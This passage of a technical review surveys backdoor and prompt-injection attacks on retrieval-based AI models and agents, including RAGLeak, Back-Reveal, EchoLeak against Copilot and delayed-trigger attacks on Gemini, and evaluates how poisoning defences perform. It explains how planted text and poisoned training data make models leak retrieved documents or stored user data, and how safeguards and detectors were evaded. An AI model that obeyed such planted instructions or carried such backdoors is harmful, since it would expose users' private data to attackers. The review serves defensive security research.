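Unlike Phantom's trigger, the emoji should barely change the query's embedding, so that the retriever still returns documents on the topic the attacker asked about. Adding the emoji left the top three documents unchanged for 80 to 86 percent of queries, and two other emojis worked about as well.

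Chen and colleagues tested three models with about 3 billion parameters each, using medical conversations, Enron emails and code. They measured success with ROUGE-L, which scores how much of two texts matches in the same order, and counted a score above 0.5 as a leak.

| Attack | Medical | Emails | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0–1% | 0% | 40–44% |
| Plain request | 3–10% | 32–58% | 52–67% |
| Copying | 94–100% | 63–72% | 87–97% |
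| Paraphrasing | 60–77% | 34–59% | 10–29% |
| RAGLeak | 91–100% | 58–73% | 86–88% |

*Share of queries that met the success threshold in the RAGLeak tests; ranges cover three models.*

The code results are inflated because untampered models met the threshold on 40 to 44 percent of queries without any attack. Programs that do similar jobs tend to look alike, so a normal answer can resemble the retrieved code. Models with the paraphrasing backdoor scored lower than models with no backdoor.

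It is possible to estimate how much of RAGLeak's score on code is real. Suppose the backdoor works on a share x of triggered queries, always producing a successful leak, and that the remaining answers pass by resemblance 44 percent of the time. For Qwen, which scored 87 percent, this gives

x + 0.44(1 − x) = 0.87,

so x is about 77 percent. The other two models give similar figures. The attack clearly works on code, though probably somewhat less often than the headline rate implies.

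A successful leak can also contain errors that matter. In one published medical example, "twice daily" came back as "three daily". In another example, several email addresses were misspelled. The attack is still worrying because, in the email example, the question was only about the dates of a golf tournament, but the retrieved message also contained a postal address and phone numbers, most of which were recoverable.

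### What the detectors missed

Chen and colleagues tried three detectors. One blocks outputs that resemble the retrieved documents. SelfDefend uses a second language model to look for malicious queries. CanaryRAG inserts random strings into the documents and checks for signs that the model is exposing them.

| Attack | No detector | Similarity filter | SelfDefend | CanaryRAG | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
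| Copying | 63–100% | 0% | 63–97% | 0–12% | 100 points |
| Paraphrasing | 10–77% | 0% | 10–74% | 0–23% | 77 points |
| RAGLeak | 58–100% | 58–100% | 57–98% | 57–99% | 10 points |

*Attack success under each detector; ranges cover three models and three datasets.*

The test's design again guarantees the similarity filter's zeros. The filter and the success measure both use a ROUGE-L threshold of 0.5, so the filter blocks any copy or paraphrase that would count as a leak. RAGLeak is not blocked because the filter checks the disguised output, while the success measure uses the recovered text.

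CanaryRAG gives a fairer comparison, and RAGLeak still did far better than the other two attacks. SelfDefend had little effect even on copying. This makes sense because it inspects the query, and an ordinary question with an added trigger contains nothing obviously malicious.

RAGLeak's disguised output is easy to spot, however, because it is not a plausible answer to the question. When Chen and colleagues had GPT-5.5 check whether each response fitted the query, it caught every triggered output, and separate copies of the small models caught 94 to 100 percent. The check took about a second per query and cost roughly one cent with GPT-5.5. They don't report how often it would block legitimate answers, so it isn't clear whether a company could use it. They also didn't test paraphrased leaks, which might pass more easily because they could read like long-winded answers.

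RAGLeak also needs much more poisoned data. By default, 40 percent of its training examples were poisoned, compared with 5 percent in the experiments by Peng and colleagues. Success rose steeply until the poisoning rate reached 20 to 40 percent, probably because a model has to learn the disguise but can already copy text. The high rate hardly matters to an attacker who trains and publishes the model, but one who only contributes data would have trouble hiding the poisoned examples, since anyone who looked through the data would soon find unreadable answers.

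Most of the evidence comes from small models, but the attack also worked on models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. It usually survived further fine-tuning on clean data, with success rates still at 89 to 100 percent on medical conversations and 54 to 86 percent on emails and code.

### Back-Reveal: everyday terms and stored user data

In the two attacks above, the attacker types the trigger and reads the answer. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (Zhang and Pei, 2026) describes Back-Reveal, an attack in which the victim types the trigger and the attacker needs no account. The attacker publishes a model as a specialised assistant for a group such as livestreamers, people caring for a relative with Alzheimer's disease, or students of AI. The trigger is one to five terms that the group already uses, such as the name of a program or a drug.

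When a query contains all the terms, in any order, the agent reads what it has stored about the user and sends it out through a tool, while still answering the question properly. In one of the paper's scenarios, the attack could expose the real identity of a streamer who performs under a pseudonym.

To find suitable terms, Zhang and Pei looked for words that are much more common in the group's texts than on the web in general. They then used pointwise mutual information,

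PMI(a, b) = log( P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) ),

to find pairs that appear together more often than chance would predict. A trigger made from such pairs is specific but still turns up in natural questions.

Adding terms narrows this trigger because a query must contain all of them, whereas in BadRAG any one term is enough.

| Terms in trigger | Activation | False activation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.3–96.6% | 0.8–1.2% |
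| 2 | 95.8–97.4% | 0.2–0.3% |
| 3 | 96.7–98.1% | 0.1–0.2% |
| 4 | 97.2–98.6% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 97.9–98.8% | 0.1% |

*Back-Reveal on models with 7 to 20 billion parameters; activation means that the agent read the stored data and then tried to send it out.*

Most of the reduction in false activation comes from the second term. Longer triggers also activated slightly more reliably, presumably because they give the model more to recognise. But the activation rate covers only queries that contain all the terms, and each extra term makes such queries rarer. The chance of a leak on a given query is roughly

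P(all terms appear) × P(activation, given all terms),

and Zhang and Pei measured only the second factor. A five-term trigger may work almost every time and still be less useful to an attacker than a two-term one.

The false activation rates come from 5,000 general-purpose questions, few of which would mention streaming software or dementia drugs. A streamer might mention the software constantly, so the backdoor could activate far more often among its intended victims, giving them more chances to notice it. The test also doesn't cover queries that contain only some of the trigger terms, such as two out of three. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that partial triggers often work, which suggests that these queries could activate the backdoor too.

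Zhang and Pei tested how often replies from the attacker's server got past NeMo Guardrails and LLM Guard, two filters that inspected retrieved text before the agent read it. The tests have limited relevance to the leak, because neither filter inspected outgoing requests and the user's data had already left by the time the reply arrived. Replies that contained only relevant information passed about 99 percent of the time with either filter. Replies that openly asked for more personal details passed 40 and 27 percent of the time, and subtler ones passed 87 and 81 percent of the time.

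The replies can lead the agent to ask the user for more information. Zhang and Pei calculate, without testing real conversations, that an attacker could collect about 7.8 of ten personal details over five turns from a fully cooperative user. Their estimate falls to 2.6 if each turn has a 50 percent chance of continuing the conversation as the attacker needs. For a cooperative user, however, the published formula gives about 5 to 6.5 details, depending on the filter, rather than 7.8.

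### How easily an agent learns to leak

Zhang and Pei used 125,000 triggered examples for each group of users, spread over 50 triggers. A single backdoor can need far fewer. When Boisvert and colleagues added 100 poisoned examples to about 4,000 clean ones, the agent leaked user data through a tool in 97 percent of tests. The rate fell to 1 percent with 80 poisoned examples and to zero with 40. There seems to be a sharp threshold, though the number of examples needed will differ between tasks and models.

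Larger models were no safer. With 5 percent of the data poisoned, the attack succeeded about 99.7 percent of the time on Qwen models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, but only 47 percent on the 3-billion-parameter version. This makes it less likely that such backdoors are limited to small models, though it doesn't show that a large model would learn RAGLeak's disguise.

Triggers in ordinary language suit attackers because they look harmless and the model learns them faster than random-looking strings. In web-browsing tests with 5 percent poisoning, a natural-sounding trigger of 100 tokens worked 98.2 percent of the time, compared with 8.4 percent for a random-looking string of the same length. Increasing the poisoning rate to 25 percent raised the random string's success rate to 59 percent but roughly halved the agent's success at its normal tasks.

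Further training did little to remove the backdoor. Boisvert and colleagues used reinforcement learning that rewarded the agent for completing clean tasks, which raised task success from 35 to 45 percent but left attack success at about 99.6 percent. The training didn't discourage leaks because the agent could leak data and still finish the task. When the payload instead sent the agent to another website, task success fell to 5 percent, a drop that a user would notice.

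### Checking where a model came from

| Attack | Trigger | Who types it | What leaks | Where it leaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | A word | Attacker | Retrieved passages | The answer, copied or paraphrased |
| RAGLeak | An emoji | Attacker | Retrieved passages | The answer, disguised |
| Back-Reveal | One to five everyday terms | Victim | Stored user data | A tool call |

All three attacks train the model to respond to the trigger, so the trigger can be simple, whereas AgentPoison and MemPoison rely on its wording. The attacker's main difficulty is hiding the leak in the answer or the tool call.

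Choosing a model from a trusted publisher and verifying that nobody has altered it since would help against all three. But this protection depends on the publisher's training data. Even a careful developer can unknowingly introduce a backdoor by fine-tuning on someone else's examples or on recordings of an agent visiting hostile web pages.

A targeted search of the data should easily find answers that repeat their own context, as in the copying attack. General-purpose safety filters are much less useful. Boisvert and colleagues ran four of them on directly poisoned examples, and none caught more than 8 percent. One also flagged 52 percent of the clean customer-service examples. A filter did catch 69 percent of the examples recorded on hostile web pages, with no false alarms, but enough poisoned examples remained to create a backdoor.

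A company that downloads a finished model usually can't inspect the training data, so it has to examine the model itself. The scanner built by Bullwinkel and colleagues relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise their poisoned examples. It prompts the model to reproduce training data, looks for recurring fragments, and tests which of them change the model's behaviour. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones.

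Those figures are for backdoors with a fixed output, which Microsoft says the scanner detects best. A leaking model's output changes with the retrieved passages. The scanner also tests possible triggers on generic prompts, which may contain nothing for such a model to leak. Detection could therefore be much worse for the attacks in this section, but none of the studies tested this.

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, analysed the weights of two small models without running them and found a token from the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors. However, an attacker who trained against the method could defeat it. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, a broader benchmark, found that some techniques could flag poisoned models but none reliably revealed the backdoor itself.

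### Controlling what leaves the system

Limits on outgoing requests would not stop the copying attack or RAGLeak, because these attacks deliver the data in an answer to a logged-in user. Access rights matter more here, because if the retriever searches only documents that the user is allowed to read, the attacker can extract only material already open to their account. Chen and colleagues list such controls among the settings they did not test. Checking whether the answer fits the question could catch some of the remaining leaks, especially RAGLeak's.

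Back-Reveal requires an agent to have permission both to read private data and to contact outside servers, and many agents have both. Zhang and Pei suggest, but did not test, allowing requests only to approved hosts, inspecting the contents of each request, and requiring explicit permission before an agent that has read private memory can send anything out.

They also describe lists of approved hosts as impractical for general-purpose search, which needs access to a wide range of sites. An assistant that uses only a few internal sources could easily adopt such a list. For agents that need the open web, separating the two permissions looks more promising because nobody has to recognise the trigger or the stolen data. But it would interrupt legitimate tasks that need both permissions, such as searching for a clinic near the user's home.

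## Disclosed attacks on commercial assistants

Microsoft 365 Copilot can read an employee's emails and files, and Microsoft built it so that outsiders could not use it. In 2025, security researchers showed that one email from a stranger could make Copilot send out what it had read. They did not tamper with its retriever or language model, and they didn't know which retriever it used.

The email was in plain language, and an ordinary work question was enough to activate it. The researchers who later found flaws in Google's Gemini also used everyday questions and replies as triggers.

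### EchoLeak: one email for many questions

Copilot answers work questions by searching the employee's mailbox, stored files, internal sites and chat history, so anyone who emails an employee adds a document to Copilot's knowledge base. Aim Labs, the research arm of Aim Security, used this to build an attack it named EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711). Aim Labs describes the attack in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025).

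The attacker sends an employee an email. When the employee later asks Copilot about a topic such as parental leave, Copilot retrieves the email along with genuine internal documents. The email's text leads Copilot to put the most sensitive information available to it into the web address of an image in its answer. The employee's browser loads the image automatically, and the request carries the information to the attacker's server. Ravia calls this "zero-click" because the employee never has to open the email or follow a link, though they do have to ask Copilot a question that retrieves the email.

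Microsoft had four safeguards that should have prevented the attack: a classifier to detect planted instructions, a filter to remove external links from answers, a browser rule restricting where images could load from, and source references that would have pointed the employee to the strange email. The email got past the classifier because it read like a note to a human colleague. The later steps used links that the filter did not detect and an image source that the browser rule allowed.

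According to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), an outside case study, Aim Labs reported the vulnerability to Microsoft in January 2025, and Microsoft fully fixed it in May, a month before the public disclosure. Microsoft made the fix on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Reddy and Gujral add that Copilot now strips certain links and images from external content, and that Microsoft reportedly introduced options to keep external messages out of Copilot's context in some settings.

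The retrieval method matters most for trigger design. Ravia points out that an email with a single embedding is close to only a few of the questions an employee might ask. An attacker could study the company and guess the likely questions, but Ravia expects this to work poorly. The attacker could instead spread the attack over the embedding space, either with many emails or with one very long email that the system splits into passages.

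Aim Labs first considered altering the payload's text to spread copies of it across the embedding space. Under one of OpenAI's embedding models, random changes to a text could lower its cosine similarity to the original to 0.7, less than the similarity between a phrase about greeting cards and one about the philosophy of science. A language model should still understand the altered text. But Microsoft does not disclose Copilot's retriever, so Aim Labs couldn't tell where the copies would be in its embedding space. Instead, they wrote a long email that covered a series of ordinary workplace topics and repeated the payload under each one.

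If the system cuts the email into passages p₁, …, pₘ, it retrieves at least one of them when

max sim(pⱼ, q) > s(q),

where the maximum runs over the passages and s(q) is the cut-off score for the query. The attacker wants this to hold for as many queries as possible. The other half of the usual condition, that clean queries should not retrieve the document, is gone. EchoLeak therefore has a trigger only in a loose sense, since almost any common work topic will do.

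An attacker can use a trigger that fires often when the payload is hard to notice. Phantom's insults would give the attack away if they appeared in every other answer, but EchoLeak's victim would see, at most, what looked like a broken image, and each extra retrieval would give the attacker another chance to steal data.

The question also affects what leaks, because the email can expose only what is in Copilot's context at that moment: the conversation, the documents fetched for the answer, and details such as names that Copilot loads in advance. Copilot tends to retrieve an email that covers personnel topics together with personnel documents.

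Ravia reports that Copilot retrieved the email for questions on "various topics" but gives no retrieval rate. Ravia also states that Microsoft confirmed that no customers were affected. Reddy and Gujral say only that there was no evidence of exploitation, which seems safer because the attack was designed to leave the victim nothing to report.

### Gemini: an action that waits for a reply

Google's Gemini generally would not use certain sensitive tools while processing untrusted text. If a document contained an instruction to save something to Gemini's long-term memory, for example, Gemini would not follow it.

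*Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation*, published on Embrace The Red by the security researcher Johann Rehberger in February 2025, describes an attack that plants false information in Gemini's memory. The attack begins when the user asks Gemini to summarise a document. Text hidden in the document makes Gemini include in its summary an instruction to save certain "facts" about the user if the user gives a short, common reply. The summary ends with a question that invites such a reply. When the user answers, Gemini treats saving the "facts" as the user's request. In the demonstration, Gemini recorded that Rehberger was 102 years old and believed the Earth was flat.

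The safeguard determined the form of this trigger. It blocked the action in the turn when Gemini read the document, so the attacker had to delay the action until a later turn. By then the instruction was part of Gemini's own summary, and the newest input came from the user, whom Gemini is supposed to obey. The trigger therefore had to be something the user would type, preferably something that sounded like consent.

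It also had to be common. Leaving aside other ways for the attack to fail,

P(success) = P(document read) × P(reply, given read) × P(obeys, given both).

A rare phrase would reduce the middle factor to almost zero. Unlike AgentPoison's trigger, this one does not affect retrieval, because the system has already read the document when the trigger arrives. The trigger can therefore be as ordinary as the attacker likes.

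The attack's conditional instruction was visible in the summary, and Gemini displayed a notice when it saved a memory. Google rated both the likelihood and the impact of the attack as low. Rehberger had reported the underlying technique more than a year before the memory attack. According to Techzine, Google responded to the earlier attacks by restricting how Gemini displayed links, which closed the known route for getting data out, but took no further steps against the delay.

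### From false memories to open windows

Six months later, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, applied the same delay to tools with more serious effects. They sent calendar invitations and emails with instructions in the title or subject line. Gemini read the title when the user asked about upcoming events. When the user then thanked it, Gemini opened the windows of the flat, switched on the boiler, or started a Zoom call that streamed video of the user to the attacker.

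Google had designed Gemini to prevent one agent from triggering another. Only a central model, the orchestrator, can start agents, and it starts a separate one for each service. Each agent's context is private, but its output goes back to the orchestrator. When the calendar agent reads out a poisoned event title, the instruction therefore reaches the orchestrator, which can start the home agent when the user sends their next message.

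The triggers varied with the task. In the demonstrations that moved from the calendar to the home or to other apps, the trigger was thanks or a similar short acknowledgement from the user. Almost any word could trigger the deletion of a calendar event. One data theft used two invitations. The first made Gemini build a web address from the titles of the user's meetings, and the second made it open that address once the user said thanks. Opening the address sent the titles of six meetings to an outside server.

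Nassi and colleagues count 14 attack scenarios and rate ten of them as high risk or worse. They did not repeat the memory attack, which Rehberger had already shown, and they describe a self-spreading worm mainly as an extension of their email theft. Their ratings are a poor guide to how often an attack works, because the "likelihood" score measures how easy an attack is to attempt, based on the equipment, skill, knowledge and preparation it requires and how much the victim has to do. They ran the tests on their own accounts and report no success rates. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), which analyses the Zoom attack, notes that a question about the calendar is not guaranteed to activate it.

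Google took this report more seriously than the earlier one. Nassi and colleagues notified Google in February 2025, and by June it had prepared a statement for their paper. By then it required explicit approval for many sensitive operations, handled suspicious links better, and had added a classifier for planted instructions. Google deployed these measures before the paper came out and tested them by rerunning the original prompts with many variations, but it gives no figures. In the statement, Google calls the attacks "theoretical", although it had received videos of them working.

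Explicit approval is the measure that counters the delayed trigger. A user who says "thanks" has not agreed to open the windows, and if the assistant must ask for separate confirmation, the attacker has no reason to wait for the user's reply.

### The disclosures of 2026

Invitations were still a problem in January 2026, when the company Miggo Security disclosed that a plain-language instruction in a calendar event's description could lie dormant until the user asked Gemini a routine question about their schedule. Gemini then summarised the user's private meetings and wrote the summary into a new event, which the attacker could often see in company calendars. Dataconomy's *Miggo Security bypasses Google Gemini defenses via calendar invites* (2026) reports that the attack got past a separate model Google was already using to detect malicious prompts. The flaw had been fixed by the time of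 publication, according to SiliconANGLE's *Indirect prompt injection in Google Gemini enabled unauthorized access to meeting data* (2026).

In this case the trigger was the question itself, and the attack did not need a second reply.

Rehberger also made delayed tool use work in Microsoft 365 Copilot, so the technique is not specific to Gemini. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* describes the attack and how an attacker could combine planted memories with data theft, so that a single compromise affected later conversations. Microsoft has patched these flaws (CVE-2026-24299).

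In a June 2026 post on guarding AI memory, Microsoft (2026) describes a scenario in which an assistant reads a document containing an attacker's instructions but doesn't act on them until days later, when a message in an unrelated conversation activates them. The instructions then change the assistant's memory so that the attacker receives updates to the user's schedule. Microsoft's countermeasures apply when the assistant writes to memory. Classifiers remove suspected instructions from the text, and a further check looks for actions that don't match the user's task. Checking at that point makes sense because the length of the delay doesn't matter.

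Two other Copilot flaws from 2026 sound similar but involve no dormant trigger. *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) describes an attack that stole emails, files and login codes as soon as the victim clicked a link. Microsoft patched it in June, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft 365 Copilot can be turned into a one-click data theft tool*. In the other, CoSnitch, a web page planted lasting instructions in Copilot Personal's memory when the user asked for a summary of the page. According to the United Nations University, CoSnitch was reported in December 2025 and patched in August 2026, and the planted memories survived password changes.

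### Companies that ask to be remembered

Security researchers carried out all of these attacks. The best evidence that people use similar methods on the public is a February report by Microsoft (2026) on what it calls "AI recommendation poisoning". Over 60 days, Microsoft found 50 different prompts from 31 companies in links in email traffic. The links were typically behind buttons that offered an AI summary of a web page. Clicking one opened the user's assistant with a pre-filled prompt to summarize the page and remember the company as a trusted source.

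Microsoft traced the trend to free tools marketed as a way to get cited by AI systems. Every case involved a real business, including one security vendor. Some ran health and finance sites, where a biased recommendation could cause serious harm.

Whether this counts as a triggered attack depends on the wording of the prompt. Some companies asked to be treated as a reliable source in general, which would affect any later answer. Others asked to be the preferred source on one subject, such as cryptocurrency or event planning. The planted preference then matters only when the user raises that subject, so the subject acts as a natural trigger. This trigger is written in plain words, and the assistant has to apply the preference where it is relevant. Laboratory memory attacks such as MemPoison instead optimise a phrase so that the intended query retrieves the poisoned entry.

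The click also helps the company by putting the prompt in the user's own input box, which gives the assistant reason to treat it as the user's request. Attackers who use delayed tool use get the same advantage when the user thanks the assistant.

Microsoft counted attempts but did not report how many users clicked or how many assistants stored the instruction. It found that effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and it could no longer reproduce several previously reported attacks on Copilot. Its protections include filters for known injection patterns and a page where users can inspect and delete saved memories.

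| Case | Assistant | What activates it | Dormant trigger? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Microsoft 365 Copilot | A question on any of many work topics | Loosely |
| Rehberger, 2025 | Gemini | A short reply | Yes |
| Nassi and colleagues | Gemini assistants | Usually a word of thanks | Yes |
| Miggo Security | Gemini | A question about the schedule | Yes |
| Rehberger, 2026 | Microsoft Copilot | A later message | Yes |
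| SearchLeak | Microsoft 365 Copilot | A click on a link | No |
| CoSnitch | Copilot Personal | A request to summarise the hostile page | No |
| Recommendation poisoning | Several | A click, then sometimes a topic | In some cases |

*Triggers in disclosed attacks on commercial assistants.*

### Why plain language was enough

No published account of these attacks describes a trigger found by gradient search. This seems to conflict with Chang and colleagues' finding that unoptimised text never reached the generator.

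The disclosed attacks probably worked without optimised text because these products retrieve planted documents more readily. Chang and colleagues used standard research collections, where a planted passage has to outscore many others. When a user asks an assistant for this week's events, it retrieves a planted invitation by its date, regardless of the embedding. A mailbox is also much smaller than Wikipedia. EchoLeak did have to be relevant to the user's question, and it relied on length instead of optimisation.

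Optimisation would also have been difficult because Phantom and AgentPoison need the retriever's parameters, which Microsoft and Google do not publish. Phantom's documents rarely worked on retrievers they weren't optimised for, though they did work on ChatRTX's. Aim Labs found that a list of workplace topics worked without optimisation.

Attackers may still have a use for optimised triggers. A researcher who reports a flaw needs only one convincing demonstration, so they naturally take the simplest route. A criminal who wants a document to stay hidden until a particular company is mentioned has a harder problem, which none of the disclosed attacks tried to solve.

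The disclosures are also a selected sample. Researchers publish attacks that worked, usually after the vendor has fixed them, and seldom mention products on which the attacks failed. Many of these researchers work for companies that sell protection against such attacks. Without success rates, readers can't tell whether an attack works reliably or worked only once, in a recorded demonstration.

### What attackers do on the open web

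Scans of public web pages avoid some of this selection. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) searched 1.2 billion addresses from an October 2025 web archive and found planted instructions on 9,676 pages, or about eight in a million. Two further sources brought the total to 15,387 instructions. Fifty-four templates accounted for 95 percent of them, and 99 percent simply told the model to drop its task and do something else.

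Only 13 of the 15,387 were attempts to steal data, and nine of those targeted only the system prompt. Many of the rest came from site owners who wanted to stop AI systems from copying their content or to expose automated visitors. Some instructions applied only if the reader was an AI, which is a kind of condition, but one unrelated to what the user asked.

These instructions rarely worked. In 5,200 trials on 13 models, the highest compliance rate was 8 percent, for smaller models that received the page as plain text. When the page kept its structure, the rate fell to between 0.2 and 1.1 percent.

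Google scanned the same archive and found mostly pranks, promotion and attempts to deter AI agents. It found few attempts to steal data and no significant use of the methods researchers published in 2025. Malicious cases rose by 32 percent between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gives no absolute numbers, so the increase could be from a very low base.

*Fooling AI Agents*, from Unit 42 at the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes pages that tried to trigger payments, delete databases or get a fraudulent advertisement past an AI reviewer. The advertisement's page contained 24 injection attempts, some disguised or encoded. Unit 42 calls such attacks "actively weaponized" but knows of no confirmed case in which one fooled a working ad reviewer. Most of the prompts it saw relied on persuasion, such as a false claim of authority.

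Nobody has yet reported an optimised trigger in the wild, but these studies were unlikely to find one. Khodayari and colleagues searched for 3,963 known phrases, mostly variations on telling a model to ignore its instructions, because a perplexity check on over a billion pages would have required too much computation. Google also began with familiar phrases. Neither a string of optimised gibberish nor a fluent document that never mentions AI would contain these phrases.

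Both scans also covered only public pages, whereas EchoLeak and the Gemini invitations arrived through private mailboxes and calendars. For its report, Microsoft did examine email traffic, but it looked for links to AI assistants with words such as "remember" in the prompt. None of the three searches would have found an email like EchoLeak's.

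## How well defences find triggered documents

Before its trigger appears, a poisoned document is stored among thousands or millions of ordinary ones, and most queries don't retrieve it. A defence can act at five points, with different evidence available at each.

| Stage | What a defence can examine | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Admission to the knowledge base | The document's text, source and embedding | The query that will activate it |
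| Retrieval | Which passages reach the top k | Any sign of the document, unless the query contains the trigger |
| Generation | The retrieved passages side by side, and the answer | A reliable way to tell a false passage from a true one |
| Tool call | The requested action and its recipient | The reason for the request |
| Investigation | The query and the bad output | Incidents that nobody reported |

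Admission to the corpus is the only stage at which a defence can always inspect a dormant document. Phantom's gibberish and plain command should be easy to spot at that stage, but BadRAG's one-sided news articles are real, and nothing in their text is wrong.

### Why clean queries find nothing

The obvious way to check a system is to send it many test questions and read the answers. Suppose a share f of the test queries contains the trigger and the attack works on a share a of those. The chance that n test queries expose it at least once is

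1 − (1 − fa)ⁿ.

If the trigger is a name that appears in one query in 10,000 and the attack succeeds on 80 percent of those queries, 1,000 test queries have a 7.7 percent chance of exposing it. Reaching a 95 percent chance would take about 37,000 queries.

For an inserted trigger, f is zero, so no number of ordinary queries will reveal the triggered document. Guessing the trigger is also impractical, because a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens allows about 2.4 × 10²² five-token phrases.

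A defender can raise f for natural triggers by inserting each of a long list of brands and famous people into unrelated questions, then looking for any document that is retrieved only when a particular name is present. This check seems worthwhile because Phantom's best triggers were names of this kind, but none of the defences below uses it.

### A benchmark with three triggered attacks

Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, ran 13 attacks against seven defences on five standard question-answering datasets and ten expanded versions of them. Of the 13 attacks, only AgentPoison, BadRAG and Phantom use triggers, and the goal for all three was to make the model say "I don't know". The benchmark therefore has no results on triggered leakage or tool misuse.

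The default system retrieved five passages using Contriever and cosine similarity, then generated answers with GPT-4o-mini. To make the expanded datasets, the researchers added either five or 30 texts per target question that supported the correct answer.

| Attack | Standard dataset | Five texts added | Thirty texts added |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentPoison | 99% | 5% | 3% |
| BadRAG | 35% | 1% | 1% |
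| Phantom | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 62% | 11% | 3% |
| CorruptRAG-AK | 88% | 50% | 20% |

*Attack success on Natural Questions. CorruptRAG-AK plants a text that presents the correct answer as out of date.*

Phantom's success rates of zero come from the use of cosine similarity. When Zhang and colleagues switched to the dot product, Phantom succeeded on 97 percent of questions and BadRAG on 81 percent. Cosine similarity removes the advantage that Phantom gains from embeddings with large norms, so choosing it may be an easy partial defence against this family of attacks, although it did nothing to stop AgentPoison.

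The researchers conclude from the expanded datasets that a richer knowledge base passively reduces the harm from poisoning. This probably overstates the protection, because each added text began with the target question, which is also how PoisonedRAG gets its texts retrieved. AgentPoison's documents had filled the top five results, and the new texts pushed nearly all of them out. A defender could only repeat this by knowing in advance what people will ask, whereas a triggered attack is designed to work on questions that nobody predicted.

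### What the seven defences did

| Defence | AgentPoison | BadRAG | Phantom | PoisonedRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 35% | 0% | 62% |
| Perplexity filter | 100% | 35% | 4% | 60% |
| Filter for unusually long embeddings | 100% | 36% | 3% | 61% |
| Rephrasing the query | 48% | 34% | 30% | 62% |
| RobustRAG | 49% | 30% | 14% | 31% |
| InstructRAG | 4% | 15% | 0% | 57% |
| AstuteRAG | 8% | 1% | 0% | 58% |
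| TrustRAG | 2% | 1% | 0% | 5% |

*Attack success on standard Natural Questions with cosine similarity; PoisonedRAG is the black-box version.*

The retriever never returned Phantom's documents in the undefended system, so the refusals in the Phantom column under rephrasing (30 percent) and RobustRAG (14 percent) are probably side effects of the defences. Some of the refusals attributed to AgentPoison and BadRAG under those two defences are therefore likely to be side effects too.

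The two document filters had no effect on AgentPoison. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the variety of texts in a large collection, which makes it hard to set a threshold that separates poisoned documents from merely unusual ones.

InstructRAG, AstuteRAG and TrustRAG appear to work very well against the triggered attacks. All three let the model use its own knowledge when the retrieved passages seem unhelpful or suspect. Under AgentPoison, every retrieved passage was planted, yet the model still answered 67 to 71 percent of questions correctly with these defences, so the correct answers must have come from its training data. Training data can supply public facts, but it wouldn't help an employee who asks about the company's travel rules, because the model has never seen them. Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) make the same objection to AstuteRAG and TrustRAG in *PRA-RAG*.

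TrustRAG also lowers accuracy, in most settings by more than 20 percent compared with an undefended system that is not under attack. It groups the retrieved passages and discards suspicious groups, and according to its logs, it often discarded all five passages when all five were harmless. Zhang and colleagues conclude that existing defences do not provide robust protection, and the results for triggered documents mostly support this.

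The benchmark is inconsistent about what the attacker can do. It excludes one attack because it assumes attackers can't alter a user's query, but it includes AgentPoison, whose optimised phrase also has to get into the query somehow.

### Answering from each passage separately

In RobustRAG, which Chong Xiang and colleagues published in 2024, the model answers the question once for each passage, using only that passage, so a planted command can corrupt only one answer. The system then combines the answers using the keywords they share.

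Suppose a customer asks how long they have to return an Xbox, and the retriever returns five passages. Four give 30 days and a planted one gives 90. The system answers from each passage separately and reports the majority answer, so it correctly reports 30 days. If three of the five passages are planted, the same procedure reports 90 days.

PRA-RAG, the method of Tan and colleagues, compares groups of passages before the model answers. It takes every possible group of n passages, represents each group as a point in the embedding space, and looks for the smallest ball that contains more than half of the points. The group at the centre of that ball supplies the evidence for the answer. With K retrieved passages, of which ε are poisoned, its guarantee requires that groups made up only of clean passages outnumber the rest:

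C(K − ε, n) > ½ C(K, n),

where C(K, n) is the number of ways to choose n passages from K. For five passages in groups of two, there are ten groups.

| Poisoned passages | Clean groups out of ten | PRA-RAG's condition | Simple majority of passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | Holds | Holds |
| 2 | 3 | Fails | Holds |
| 3 | 1 | Fails | Fails |

*A worked example with five retrieved passages.*

PRA-RAG's guarantee can therefore stop applying while most of the retrieved passages are still clean, because one poisoned passage contaminates every group that includes it. In the main experiments, the system retrieved eight passages and used groups of three. One poisoned passage leaves 35 of the 56 groups clean, but two leave only 20, which is fewer than half. The researchers report a poisoning rate of 20 percent, or 1.6 passages out of eight, so some of the tests may have been outside the guarantee.

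The guarantee also limits only the angle by which poisoning can shift the embedding of the selected evidence. It does not ensure a correct answer. The published limits under attack range from about 0.8 to 2.3 radians, so the loosest allow a shift past a right angle (1.57 radians), where similarity is zero.

PRA-RAG did much better in practice than this loose limit suggests. With Mistral-7B on Natural Questions, it cut PoisonedRAG's success rate from 46 to 1 percent, while accuracy on the unpoisoned collection barely changed (61 to 60 percent). It took about 6 seconds per query, compared with about 26 for RobustRAG, which calls the model once for each passage.

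A trigger can break the assumption that both methods share. Chen, Xiang and colleagues designed AgentPoison to fill all the top-k results with poisoned documents. It did so every time on the benchmark's standard datasets, which gives the attacker all five votes.

Phantom, at the other extreme, plants only one document, which the other four retrieved passages would outvote. Answering from each passage separately should work well against such an attack, provided that the other four contain an answer.

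### RADAR and the passages with no answer

That last condition turns out to matter a great deal. Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *RADAR*, also start with a separate answer from each passage. A small language model then judges how far each pair of answers agrees or conflicts, and the system chooses which passages to keep by minimising

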